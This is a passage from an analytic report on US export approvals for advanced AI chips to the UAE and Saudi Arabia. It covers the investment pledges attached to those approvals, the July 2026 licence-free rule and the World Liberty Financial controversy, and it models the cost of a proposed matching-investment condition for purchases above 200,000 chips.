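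Such a system could reveal misuse through rented computing power. However, the embassy describes it as a pilot, and it covers G42's own clusters, whereas American companies were to own most of the chips in the country. *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by the Senate Banking Democrats, objects that G42 can now shape the standards for judging its own conduct. The report also repeats press accounts that US intelligence officials linked G42 to technology that China used to improve its missiles.

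Less is on record about the investment than about the chips. On 5 June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Emirati official, met Commerce Secretary Lutnick to review the first year. Their progress report showed the UAE "significantly ahead" of its first-year investment targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy did not publish the targets, the amount invested or a separate figure for data centers, so "ahead" could refer to money spent, contracts signed or further announcements.

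Several Emirati projects in the United States have names, and they differ in how firm they are:

- The AI Infrastructure Partnership brings together MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, with BlackRock, Microsoft and others. It aims to raise up to $100 billion for data centers and the energy they need. That is a target for all the partners together, and the Emirati share is not public.
- MGX is also an investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project in the United States. UAE Preferred's *Monthly Brief*, a promotional newsletter, calls this investment "equivalent" to the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi but does not put a sum on it.
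- Core42, a unit of G42, has taken 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted office building in Minneapolis. Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reports that it signed on as the main tenant.

The Minneapolis project is the most definite of the three and by far the smallest. Its 20 megawatts are a tenth of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Core42 is renting the space, and a tenant's rent may help a developer borrow, but a lease is not obviously an investment as the accord uses the term. Bloomberg Law describes the lease as part of G42's push to compete for AI business in the United States, so G42 may have wanted it anyway.

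MGX's stake in Stargate could by itself be large enough to meet the White House's standard for the first gigawatt. It is the closest known example of an Emirati data center being paired with an American one, but the evidence for the pairing comes from the side that has to show it is keeping its promise.

MGX has also bought stakes in the American AI developers OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which may spend the money on computing power, salaries or anything else. Whether the stakes count as matching investment depends on how broadly Commerce interprets "digital infrastructure".

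### Licence-free access from July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring chip licences for the main buyers in the UAE. It set out the change in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect the same day without a public comment period.

| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
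| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned companies and other firms | Licence needed unless BIS approves the firm by name |

BIS also moved the UAE into a group of close partners that can receive many military and sensitive civilian goods under licence exceptions. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the group includes NATO countries and that the UAE is its only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their controls on weapons and related technology. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

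Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS widened the exceptions for recipients it approves by name but kept the underlying controls. Press coverage often gave the mistaken impression that BIS had abolished licensing for the UAE. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* adds that G42 and Core42 gained licence-free access only to advanced computing equipment.

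BIS gave defence cooperation as its first reason. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had since supported Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after that war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TNW cites. BIS also cited the UAE's export controls and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East.

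Investment was another reason. BIS valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion", whereas the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. Investing $140 billion a year since the pledge, the average needed to meet it in ten years, would not have closed that gap by July 2026. BIS was probably counting something broader, such as the state funds' holdings of American shares and bonds, or money the UAE had promised but not yet spent.

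The UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the press release accompanying the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The rule itself does not make matching investment a condition of access, so an exporter shipping chips to Microsoft or G42 in Abu Dhabi does not have to show that any such investment has taken place.

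### MGX and World Liberty Financial

The rule's favourable treatment of MGX, set out in a single sentence, drew the sharpest criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision corrupt because of MGX's business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024. She asked for Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify before Congress.

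World Liberty received Emirati money in two ways. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty for about half a billion dollars. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, the Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million of this up front. In May 2025, the month of the chip accord, World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's digital currency, USD1.

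USD1 is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer backs with reserves to keep it worth one dollar. The issuer can earn interest on the reserves for as long as someone holds the tokens. The Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of which would go to the Trump family.

The staff report lists ten decisions since March 2025 that it considers favourable to the UAE, including the end of Biden's chip rule, the plan for 500,000 chips a year and the authorization for G42. According to the report, the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

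Helberg had rejected the idea at the February hearing, when Democrats raised the World Liberty stake. He argued that the United States wants to export AI chips, so it was wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. The CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the July rule that the financial dealings had influenced it. TNW adds that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

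The payments and the policy decisions are both documented, but the link between them is inferred from timing. That inference is weak for some of the decisions, because the end of Biden's rule helped buyers in many countries, and Humain received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. The July rule is harder to explain as general policy, because Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get the same status. The war with Iran could also explain the UAE's promotion, but it does not explain why BIS singled out MGX, and BIS gave no reason in the rule for doing so.

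### What the rule left of the leverage

As long as buyers needed licences, Commerce could respond to slow investment by delaying an application, without announcing anything or accusing the UAE of breaking its word. BIS estimated that its July changes would remove the need for about 50 licence applications a year, for chips and all other goods together. With so few applications, officials could treat each large chip order as a separate negotiation.

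The loss of this tool matters most for the American companies, which were to receive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year and whose access has no expiry date. Delaying an order from Microsoft because an Emirati fund had fallen behind on its investments was always awkward, and after July 2026 Commerce could no longer do so through ordinary licensing.

BIS can still amend the rule to remove a company from the list, but that is a more serious step than delaying a licence because it would publicly downgrade a partner that BIS has just praised for its help in a war. A government is unlikely to do that over a late data center project, though it might over proven diversion to China. The rule therefore probably weakened Washington's leverage over investment more than its leverage over security.

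Licensing had also required different parts of the government to agree. Approvals for companies like G42 had been contentious, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for that debate.

Other firms in the UAE can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS set no investment test for these requests. For access to the wider range of goods, it said it would weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. "Foreign policy" is broad enough for officials to consider investment.

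G42 and Core42 face the strongest remaining pressure, which concerns their ownership. They will lose access on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies or have applied to BIS and been approved again. After the rule took effect, TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

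G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 after G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Selling a majority stake to an American buyer would go much further. It would also send American money to G42's Emirati owners, reversing the flow under the 2025 accord, in which matching puts Emirati capital into American data centers.

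## Saudi Arabia: chips, security assurances and investment pledges

Saudi Arabia's was the other deal Commerce was considering turning into a general rule. In 2025 the kingdom pledged to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States, and in November of that year Commerce approved up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF). The link between chips and investment is much weaker than in the UAE's case. Commerce attached security conditions to the chips, but the public record shows only a general investment pledge alongside the approval. There is no known ratio between them, no schedule for the money, and no report of Commerce withholding a licence until the money moved.

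### Humain's chip plans

Humain launched in May 2025, the month Trump visited Riyadh, and announced deals with several American chip companies within days. It kept adding to them over the next year and a half.

| Announced | Supplier | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia | 18,000 GB300s at first, then several hundred thousand chips over five years, up to 500 megawatts |
| May 2025 | AMD | 500 megawatts over five years, a $10 billion venture |
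| By November 2025 | Qualcomm | 200 megawatts, starting in 2026 |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | About 27,000 chips, up to 84 megawatts |

The first row comes from Nvidia, and the terms with AMD and Qualcomm come from Fortune (2025). The rows cannot be added to get a total, because the 600,000 chips probably include those in the May plan. Most entries are statements of intent, which a company can make long before it has a licence, a building or a power supply.

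Humain (2025) planned to split the 600,000 chips between Saudi Arabia and the United States, in its first expansion into the American market. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, but Humain did not publish how many would stay there. If all 600,000 had been meant for Saudi Arabia, the 35,000 that Commerce approved on the same day would have covered less than 6 percent of them.

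### The $600 billion and $1 trillion pledges

During the May visit, Trump announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit puts a value on deals that add up to about $283 billion, and more than half of that is Saudi spending on American goods and services:

- nearly $142 billion of weapons and military services
- $14.2 billion of gas turbines and other energy equipment
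- $4.8 billion of Boeing aircraft
- $2 billion of services from American engineering and construction companies

This spending helps American exporters but gives Saudi Arabia no stake in anything in the United States. A further $80 billion was to come from Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber and the Saudi data center company DataVolt, for technology "in both countries". Much of that is American money, and some of it would go to Saudi Arabia. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs*, a news summary, even describes $80 billion from a similar group of companies as an investment in Humain.

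Only one item on the White House list, a $20 billion plan by DataVolt, is plainly a Saudi investment in American AI data centers. The White House described the list as just a few of the deals, so the roughly $317 billion it did not itemize may include others.

In November 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on that visit mentions infrastructure, technology and industry but gives neither a time frame for the investment nor the share meant for AI. Saudi direct investment in the United States stood at $9.5 billion in 2023, mostly in transportation, real estate and cars. To fulfill the pledge in ten years, the period the UAE proposed for its own, Saudi Arabia would have to invest about ten times that amount every year.

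### The AI partnership and the approval of 35,000 chips

On 19 November 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. This is probably the agreement the White House called an AI memorandum of understanding. The governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) lists aims including "the supply of advanced semiconductors" and "expanding high-value investments between the two countries".

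The statement mentions chips and investment in the same sentence but does not make one depend on the other. The words "between the two countries" also cover American investment in Saudi Arabia. The next paragraph promotes the kingdom's land, energy and location as advantages for building AI clusters there, which suggests that Saudi Arabia was at least as interested in attracting capital as in investing abroad.

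The statement does not specify a number of chips. The governments may have agreed on one privately, since Bloomberg Law's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) reported that under the accord the US would look favourably on exporting "a negotiated volume" of chips.

The US Commerce Department announced the approvals for Humain and G42 the same day, a few hours after Trump and the crown prince appeared at an investment forum in Washington. It set Humain's limit as computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, so the company could buy other chips within it. Commerce said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the security and reporting requirements and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that some details were still open at the time. The announcement does not mention investment.

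China was the main publicly known subject of the talks. Hawkins reported that the approvals followed months of negotiations, partly about China-related risks, and that the wider agreements with both Gulf countries included terms against diversion. Three weeks before the approvals, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would never buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

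Humain could keep that promise and still rent computing power to a Chinese customer. Other Saudi companies had ties to Chinese AI, and Fortune noted that the state oil company Aramco spoke openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Running Chinese models on American chips gave American officials a reason to want promises from the Saudi state as well as from Humain, even though it is not diversion.

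### Assurances from the Saudi government

The evidence that Washington obtained government-to-government assurances from Saudi Arabia comes from the March 2026 draft, in which Alper and Nellis found that the administration had already required them.

BIS wrote the draft and was in a position to know what Washington had asked of the Saudis. But Alper and Nellis did not report the wording of the assurances, when the kingdom gave them, or what would happen if it broke them. The assurances may be part of the 19 November partnership, which Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* describes as a government-to-government framework. Commerce noted that its approvals followed the partnership agreements with the two Gulf countries.

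Humain can control what it buys and whom it serves, while the Saudi government can stop other companies from re-exporting chips and let American inspectors into the country. The state owns Humain through the PIF, so it has both kinds of control. That makes it easier for the government to enforce its promises, but it also means that nobody independent of the government is checking whether they are kept.

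The only passage of the draft that is known to refer to Saudi Arabia therefore concerns security and not investment.

### Was it a trade?

The argument that the US traded chips for Saudi investment rests mainly on timing. Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge by nearly $400 billion in the same week that it got its chips, and the Commerce Department later described its Gulf agreements as a single approach. Lutnick had also insisted that the UAE finalize its US investment commitments before he approved chip exports, according to investingLive (2025), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report.

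Saudi Arabia also had to wait for its chips. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* described the AI deals from Trump's Gulf trip as stalled until the autumn, and Humain's approval took six months. The reporting on the Saudi talks does not attribute any of that delay to investment. But Lutnick had the same power over Saudi licences as over Emirati ones, and he could have applied the same pressure in private without it being reported.

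Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 were approved for the same number of chips on the same day, although the UAE had promised to match its chips or data centers with American investment and Saudi Arabia had made no such promise in public. This is some evidence that the US did not require a fixed amount of investment per chip, since the two approvals would probably have differed in size if investment had determined them.

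The timing is also hard to interpret because the crown prince's visit covered much more than chips. The two governments signed a defense agreement and a declaration on civil nuclear cooperation, and Trump approved a weapons package that included future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets. Saudi Arabia had at least as much reason to pledge investment in return for these as for 35,000 chips. The pledge may well have made the White House more willing to approve the chips, but if so, it did this by creating general goodwill, which a published export rule could not easily reproduce.

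### Saudi money in American AI

The clearest completed investment is Humain's purchase of $3 billion of shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain said the purchase made it a significant minority shareholder and that its holding had since become shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which merged with xAI. The investment came after the chip approval and equaled about 0.3 percent of the $1 trillion pledge.

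xAI builds large data centers in the United States, so some of the money may have paid for one. The purchase also served Humain's business at home. In November 2025 Musk had announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, and Humain presented its investment as building on that partnership.

The other candidates are less certain:

- **DataVolt:** Bisnow's *Saudi Firms Pledge More Than $20B In Data Center Projects Across U.S* reported that neither the company nor the Trump administration gave a location or size for the $20 billion plan, which would be DataVolt's first in the United States. Hours later DataVolt announced a separate $20 billion deal for servers from the American company Supermicro, for sites in both countries. No American site appears to have become public since.
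- **Humain and AMD:** Their 500 megawatts were to be spread over both countries, according to Bisnow, but neither company said how much would be in the United States.
- **Humain and Global AI:** Humain chose Global AI, an American data center company, as a partner for its American expansion. There is no public figure for what Humain has invested.

The Saudi Central Bank has also bought more American shares, adding to its holdings in hundreds of companies. Its disclosed holdings of US stocks and exchange-traded funds grew by about $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, to $7.63 billion. *AI drives expansion of Saudi Central Bank's US equity portfolio* (Arab News, 2026) linked this growth to AI. However, buyers of listed shares normally pay the previous owner, not the company, so purchases like these do little to build data centers.

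Some finance was due to flow from the United States to Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the PIF signed a memorandum with the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender that supports American exports. Under the memorandum, the bank would lend the fund's companies up to $15 billion to buy American goods and services, according to Arab News' *PIF signs $15bn financing deal with US EXIM to support strategic projects* (2026). A month earlier, Hancock (2026), in *Saudi economy redraws ambitions*, had described a kingdom turning to domestic priorities after a decade of very large investments. Both developments make it less likely that Saudi Arabia will invest close to $1 trillion in the United States soon, though neither cancels the pledge.

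### Chips in use by late 2026

Humain had American chips running in Saudi Arabia by the end of August 2026, when it and AMD announced that a cluster was serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also opened a cloud service on Nvidia chips, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among its first customers. Middle East AI News reports that Humain was already using more than 90 percent of the Nvidia cluster's capacity and planned to expand the service to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027. That would be 7 percent of the 500 megawatts in Humain's first plan with Nvidia.

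Under the October 2026 plan, Humain would first install about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, starting before the end of the year, and then about 21,000 chips from the newer Vera Rubin generation in 2027. Of the second phase's 70 megawatts, 50 would serve an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) did not name. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) adds that the second phase still depended on final agreements, and that Humain had not said whether the plan's 84 megawatts were part of its earlier targets.

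The approval for 35,000 chips is measured in computing power, so these 27,000 chips may exceed it. If a B300 counts the same as a GB300, the 6,000 chips in the first phase leave room for the equivalent of 29,000 GB300s. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would then fit only if each were no more than about 1.4 times as powerful as a GB300. A new generation of Nvidia chips could easily exceed that, and the chips Humain has already installed probably use up some of the allowance too. Humain may therefore need another approval to finish the plan, unless the American customer gets its own licence.

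Commerce had not publicly announced a larger approval for Humain by early December 2026, and Saudi Arabia had not received the licence-free access that BIS gave the main buyers in the UAE. The US government could therefore still ask for further security assurances or investment each time Humain sought more chips.

After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026, Gulf governments worried that the turmoil at the company would slow US export approvals, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals were fairly safe because they rested on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but focus more on compliance and end-use checks.

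## What 200,000 chips cost and who would have crossed the threshold

The March 2026 draft would have required investment starting at 200,000 GB300s. Buying that many and building a data center for them would cost roughly $21 billion, including about $14 billion for the computing hardware. If a buyer had to match either sum dollar for dollar, it would have had to invest that much again in the United States. But it would have owned those investments, so the requirement would probably have cost it a fraction of the amount invested. Nscale's deal with Microsoft, for about 200,000 GB300s in total, would have stayed far below the threshold in every country. A planned campus in India would have passed it.

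### The bill for 200,000 GB300s

Nvidia builds GB300s into racks, liquid-cooled cabinets that each hold 72 of the chips along with other processors and cabling. The totals below are this report's own calculations from published prices, not figures from the draft or press reports about it.

The rack price comes from *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), for which the investor newsletter Data Gravity reviewed recent purchase orders in August 2026. Buyers paid just under $5.0 million per rack, or about $5.7 million once the rack was running in an existing data center. Each rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts. The other two inputs are estimates from *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. A data center needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, and everything apart from that equipment costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server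 power.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 200,000 ÷ 72 | 2,778 |
| Chip bill | 2,778 × $5.0 million | $13.9 billion |
| Chip bill with installation | 2,778 × $5.68 million | $15.8 billion |
| Power for the racks | 2,778 × 140 kW | 389 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 389 MW × 1.3 | 506 MW |
| Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 0.389 GW × $14 billion | $5.4 billion |
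| Whole site | $15.8 billion + $5.4 billion | $21.2 billion |

The site would use as much electricity as about half a million American homes. The power estimate is consistent with that of Nscale, a British data center company, which expects 104,000 GB300s in Texas to need about 240 megawatts. At that rate, 200,000 chips would need about 460 megawatts.

Data Gravity cites media estimates of $6 million to $6.5 million per rack, which would raise the chip bill to between $16.7 billion and $18.1 billion. The bill could also be lower, because the orders Data Gravity reviewed were small and it expects the largest buyers to pay less. The bill is for complete racks, and the 72 processor modules in each one account for only about $3.4 million of its price, or $9.4 billion for the whole order.

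Other estimates of the site's total cost range from about $15 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI's all-in averages from November 2025, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, give $15 billion to $17 billion. These averages include less for hardware than the racks alone cost at the August 2026 prices. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt and that Nvidia's own figure was $50 billion to $60 billion. If both refer to total site power, the site would cost $18 billion by Bernstein's figure and $25 billion to $30 billion by Nvidia's.

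In a real contract of similar scale, Microsoft committed about $23 billion to Nscale for the use of about 200,000 GB300s, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). The price is for a multi-year service, so it presumably also covers electricity, staff and some profit for Nscale.

### Matching investment at two ratios

The draft's ratio is unknown, and so is what the investment had to match. The table works out the 200,000-chip example at a one-to-one ratio, like the UAE's, and at 25 cents on the dollar.

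| What the investment must match | One to one | 25 cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Processor modules only | $9.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Chip bill (complete racks) | $13.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Whole site | $21.2 billion | $5.3 billion |

The largest obligation is about nine times the smallest, for the same chips in the same building. At 25 cents per dollar spent on chips, the buyer would have to invest slightly more than the $3 billion Humain paid for its xAI shares, which a large company or a wealthy state could afford. At a dollar per dollar spent on the whole site, it would have to invest more than the $20 billion in DataVolt's plan for American data centers. Officials left the ratio open, so they could have made the condition anything from a modest cost to a requirement that few companies could meet.

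### Would the condition have doubled a buyer's cost?

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described the condition as effectively doubling the cost of large AI clusters for foreign buyers. It based this on the dollar-for-dollar terms that the Gulf licences reportedly included.

On those terms, a buyer would need $42.4 billion to build a $21.2 billion site, twice what the site costs. If it had to match only the chip bill, it would need about two thirds more than the site costs. If it had to invest only 25 cents on the dollar, it would need between 16 and 25 percent more. But a company that puts $21.2 billion into an American data center owns an asset. It can rent out the computing power, and it may be able to sell its stake later. The condition costs it the return it could have earned elsewhere, plus any losses from taking on more risk and tying up its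 capital.

Suppose the buyer expects to earn 7 percent a year from the American project and could earn 10 percent on other projects of similar risk. The three-point difference on $21.2 billion is about $640 million a year. If the buyer gets its capital back after five years, it loses a total of about $2.4 billion in today's money, discounted at 10 percent a year. The condition would then add 11 percent to the cost of the foreign site. Matching only the chip bill would add 7 percent, and matching the whole site at 25 cents on the dollar would add 3 percent.

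The cost depends heavily on the assumed shortfall in returns, and there is reason to expect a larger one. The buyer's foreign and American sites would both lose value if demand for AI computing fell, so the American investment would add to a risk the buyer already carries. If the buyer wanted a 12 percent return to make up for that risk and still expected 7 percent, the condition would cost it about $3.8 billion, or 18 percent of the American site's cost.

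The equipment might also become obsolete sooner than the buyer expects. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a US data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. For an American site the size of the 389-megawatt example, the difference is about $1.8 billion a year, nearly three times the assumed shortfall. The owner also needs enough customers to keep the equipment busy. Data Gravity calculates that an hour of computing on a GB300 costs the owner $2.56 if the rack is busy 90 percent of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60 percent.

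The cost of the foreign site would truly double only if the American investment became worthless. Tom's Hardware's figure therefore fairly describes the money a buyer would need under the strictest terms, but it is a poor estimate of what the condition would cost.

Difficulty raising money could still have stopped a project. Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and lost $1.02 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). A young company in that position depends on outside financing, and lenders might refuse to fund a second site however good the expected return. The rule would have burdened a Gulf state investment fund much less. A fund with cash to invest would not have trouble financing a site, and if it already wanted American data centers, the condition might have cost it nothing.

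### Stopping short of 200,000

A sharp threshold gives buyers a reason to stay just below it. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported whether a buyer of more than 200,000 chips would have had to match all of them with investment or only those above the threshold. If the condition covered all of them, one extra chip would have required the buyer to invest $14 billion or $21 billion at a one-to-one ratio.

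With the three-point shortfall and a match for the whole site, the condition costs about $12,000 for every chip the buyer owns. A buyer that stops at 200,000 chips avoids this cost. The table shows how much the condition would add to the price of each chip beyond 200,000. Each chip already costs about $106,000, including its share of the site.

| Total chips | Cost of the condition | Cost per chip above 200,000 |
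|---|---|---|
| 210,000 | $2.5 billion | $253,000 |
| 250,000 | $3.0 billion | $60,000 |
| 400,000 | $4.8 billion | $24,000 |

Hardly anyone would choose to buy 210,000 chips on these terms, but a buyer that wanted 400,000 might accept them. The rule would probably have produced a cluster of projects just under 200,000 chips and a few far above that number. Commerce could have avoided the jump by applying the ratio only to chips above 200,000, much as a higher income tax rate applies only to income above a certain level.

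Reuters reported the threshold as "200,000 chips or more", and Bloomberg as more than 200,000. A plan for exactly 200,000 chips, such as Israel's, would have met it only under Reuters's wording.

Buyers could also have avoided the investment condition by splitting a purchase between two companies or two countries. On the same assumptions, a buyer of 300,000 chips would have saved about $3.6 billion by splitting them, and could have spent part of that on a second site with its own buildings and grid connection. Splitting is a bigger drawback for a developer that wants all its chips in one place to train a single large model. A company that mainly serves customers in several countries might spread its chips out anyway.

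Buyers of faster chips would have reached the threshold with fewer of them, because the draft reportedly counted other chips by their computing power. Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 1.5 times the computing speed of the previous Blackwell version for one low-precision type of arithmetic common in AI. On that measure alone, 200,000 GB300s equal 300,000 of the older chips. Epoch AI found that performance per chip in large AI systems has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. If that continued, 125,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold after one year, 78,000 after two and 49,000 after three.

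The cost might not have fallen as quickly. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a data center using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips could cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Unless BIS raised the threshold regularly, a rule aimed at the largest projects of 2026 would have covered fairly ordinary ones by the end of the decade.

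### Large projects outside the Gulf

The table compares Nscale's contract with Microsoft and plans in South Korea, India and France with Bloomberg's version of the threshold, which counts chips by company and country. It treats every chip as a GB300 unless noted.

| Owner and country | Planned chips | Above 200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale and a partner, Norway | 52,000 | No |
| Nscale, United Kingdom | 23,000 | No |
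| Nscale, Portugal | 12,600, and later over 66,000 faster ones | Only if the later chips are about 2.8 times as fast |
| Naver, South Korea | Over 60,000 | No |
| All South Korean buyers together | Over 260,000 | No; possibly if BIS counted by country |
| AM Group, India | About 500,000 | Yes |
| Fluidstack, France | Close to 500,000 | Yes, but since abandoned |

Nscale (2025) announced the expanded Microsoft contract in October 2025. More than half of the chips, about 104,000, were to go to Texas, where they need no export licence. The other three sites were to receive 87,600 in total, so the deal would have stayed below the threshold even if BIS had counted all of Nscale's foreign chips together. The sites would still have been large enough to face the draft's lower requirements, such as assurances from the Norwegian, British and Portuguese governments under the Reuters version.

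If the condition had applied, Nscale might already have met it. The company planned more chips in Texas than in all three European countries combined, which would satisfy a one-to-one match by capacity. In August 2026 it also closed about $3 billion of loans for its sites in Texas and North Carolina, mainly to install chips and related equipment (Nscale, 2026). The press reports also don't cover whether borrowed money would have counted as foreign investment.

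Microsoft has since reportedly pulled out of Nscale's British site (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). It also reportedly declined an option to rent more capacity in Texas (Lee, 2026, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*). Of the 461,000 chips that Nscale had running or under contract at the end of August 2026, only about 25,000 were running. A threshold based on chips owned would therefore take effect years after one based on chips ordered.

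Nscale could come closest to the threshold in Portugal. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* reports plans for more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips at a site there from late 2027. Two years of progress at Epoch AI's average rate would make a chip about 2.6 times as fast, which would leave Nscale just short of the threshold. Nscale is also building a data center in Norway for the Chinese company ByteDance, and BIS would have had to add any chips Nscale owned there to the 52,000.

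Counting by company made a large difference for South Korea, where planned additions exceed 200,000 chips in total but not for any single buyer. Nvidia (2025) announced that the country would add more than 260,000 Nvidia chips over several years. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai each planned about 50,000, and the cloud business of Naver, an internet company, planned more than 60,000. Naver will also run some of the government's chips, but even all of them would bring its total to only about 110,000.

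If BIS had counted chips by country, as the wording of Alper and Nellis allows, South Korea might have crossed the threshold without any of its companies coming close, and the government would have had to decide who paid. Some of the country's chips are a different model meant for robotics and industrial work, so it would reach the equivalent of 200,000 GB300s only if its chips were on average at least 77 percent as powerful as a GB300.

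AM Group's project in India is the clearest case above the 200,000-chip threshold. The Indian energy company plans a one-gigawatt campus in Greater Noida, near Delhi, with about 500,000 chips and full capacity by 2030, according to its announcement carried by AAP. It put the total investment at about $25 billion, so matching the full amount dollar for dollar would have required investing about another $25 billion in the United States.

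The numbers don't fit together well. At the prices Data Gravity found, 500,000 GB300s would cost about $35 billion, not counting buildings. AM Group may expect much cheaper chips, or expect its customers to bring some of their own. The agreement with the state government is non-binding, and it is unclear whether AM Group would run the campus itself (Oladimeji, 2026, *AM Group To Establish 1GW Data Center Campus in Northern India*). If three operators each owned a third of the chips, none would have crossed the threshold.

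AM Group has taken some steps towards building the campus. Power Line's *AM Group commences development of gigawatt scale AI compute hub* (2026) reports that an affiliate received a letter of intent for the land for the first 350 megawatts, which are due by 2028. At the same ratio of chips to power as the whole campus, this first part would hold about 175,000 chips. It would pass the threshold if the chips were 15 percent faster than GB300s, which is very likely for chips bought so close to 2028.

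Fluidstack, a cloud company, announced a project of the same size in France in February 2025, a one-gigawatt site with close to 500,000 chips and €10 billion for the first phase. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the company had abandoned the project.

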